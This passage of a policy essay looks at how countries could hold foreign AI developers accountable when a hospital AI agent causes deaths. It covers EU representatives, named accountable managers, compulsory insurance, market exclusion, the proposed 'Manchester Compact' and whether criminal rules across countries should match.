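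The same approach could work for hospital software once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. It would partly answer Meta's complaint that a company can satisfy the AI Act in 26 countries and face prosecution in Italy. But the approach depends on good standards, because a developer that met a weak standard would have a defence even if its own engineer had found a deadly fault. Courts should treat compliance as evidence of care, without letting it excuse a danger the company knew about. The approach also might not cover the manager in Dublin, because Ireland can choose whether to take part in EU criminal laws.

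### Remedies that do not need extradition

Countries can also set conditions for selling AI systems in their markets. Under the AI Act, foreign developers of general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative inside the EU, and developers of high-risk systems will have to do the same. The representative keeps technical documents for regulators and must resign if the developer breaks the rules. In the Milan case, the authorities could get some of the records from the representative instead of requesting them from California. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets victims claim compensation from the representative of a foreign manufacturer.

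But it would be wrong to make the representative criminally liable for decisions made in California. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition app from their stores after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. A local employee is easy to arrest, which makes the law more effective but also easier to abuse.

A better target is a named manager with real authority over safety. Since 2016, British banks have had to put a senior manager in charge of each important area. The regulator must approve the manager, whose responsibilities are set out in writing. If AI developers had to do this before selling to hospitals, prosecutors would know who could have delayed a release. They might still be unable to reach the manager, but a regulator could refuse to approve him for another such job. Experience in banking also suggests that this helps regulators more than prosecutors.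 Recklessly causing a bank to fail became a crime in the same year, and nobody appears to have been convicted of it.

Compulsory insurance has worked for oil tankers. Under a 1992 convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a certificate of insurance, and countries can keep uninsured tankers out of their ports. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, wherever the shipowner is. A health service could likewise require a certificate before connecting an AI agent to its pumps.

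Insurance generally can't cover criminal fines, so a court might also need a deposit to draw on. In the draft of Italy's AI offence, the largest fine for a company was about €1.5 million. A large developer could easily deposit that much with the Italian authorities, but a start-up might stay out of the market instead.

Finally, a country can exclude the product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. Because OpenAI wanted Italian customers, the authority had leverage that it apparently lacked when it fined Clearview AI.

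Exclusion would therefore work against the Californian developer, which sells to clinics, but not against an open model that people have already downloaded. Exclusion can also hurt patients if the agent prevents more mistakes than it makes. Regulators could limit that harm by banning only the dangerous permission, here control over the speed of a drip. None of these measures condemns anyone the way a manslaughter conviction does, but they could protect patients years before an extradition case ended.

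### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

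- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a rule about liability, and the announcement doesn't specify who would pay or face prosecution if a developer failed to report an incident. The plan could still help prosecutors. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss, and if countries adopted precise ones, courts could use them to judge whether a developer had been careless, as Gless and Ligeti propose for cars.

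G20 agreements are not usually binding, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, Britain may have neither an agreement nor an AI law.

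### Should the rules be the same everywhere?

Letting countries differ has good reasons behind it. Italy, Britain and France have already chosen different offences. Nobody yet knows which approach prevents the most deaths, and researchers can compare approaches only if countries try different ones. A treaty signed now might lock in a poor rule for decades. Countries also disagree about how much risk is acceptable and when carelessness deserves prison, and voters may reasonably expect their own parliament to decide.

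A developer that moves to a country with lenient manslaughter laws can still be prosecuted where its AI agent kills someone. The usual objection to letting countries set their own rules, that they will weaken them to attract business, therefore applies less to manslaughter than to tax. The greater danger is that a government will protect a valuable AI company by being slow to send evidence or extradite its executives.

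Governments similarly feared that the bribery convention would reduce their companies' exports. Basarik Kasap disputes this in *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention* and distinguishes between countries that ratify the convention and countries that enforce it. Even if the fear was exaggerated for bribery, governments may be more protective of AI companies, which many of them consider vital to national security.

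Countries could cooperate without having identical criminal laws. They could agree to report serious incidents, preserve evidence and extradite people for grossly negligent killing, while remaining free to punish lesser faults under their own laws.
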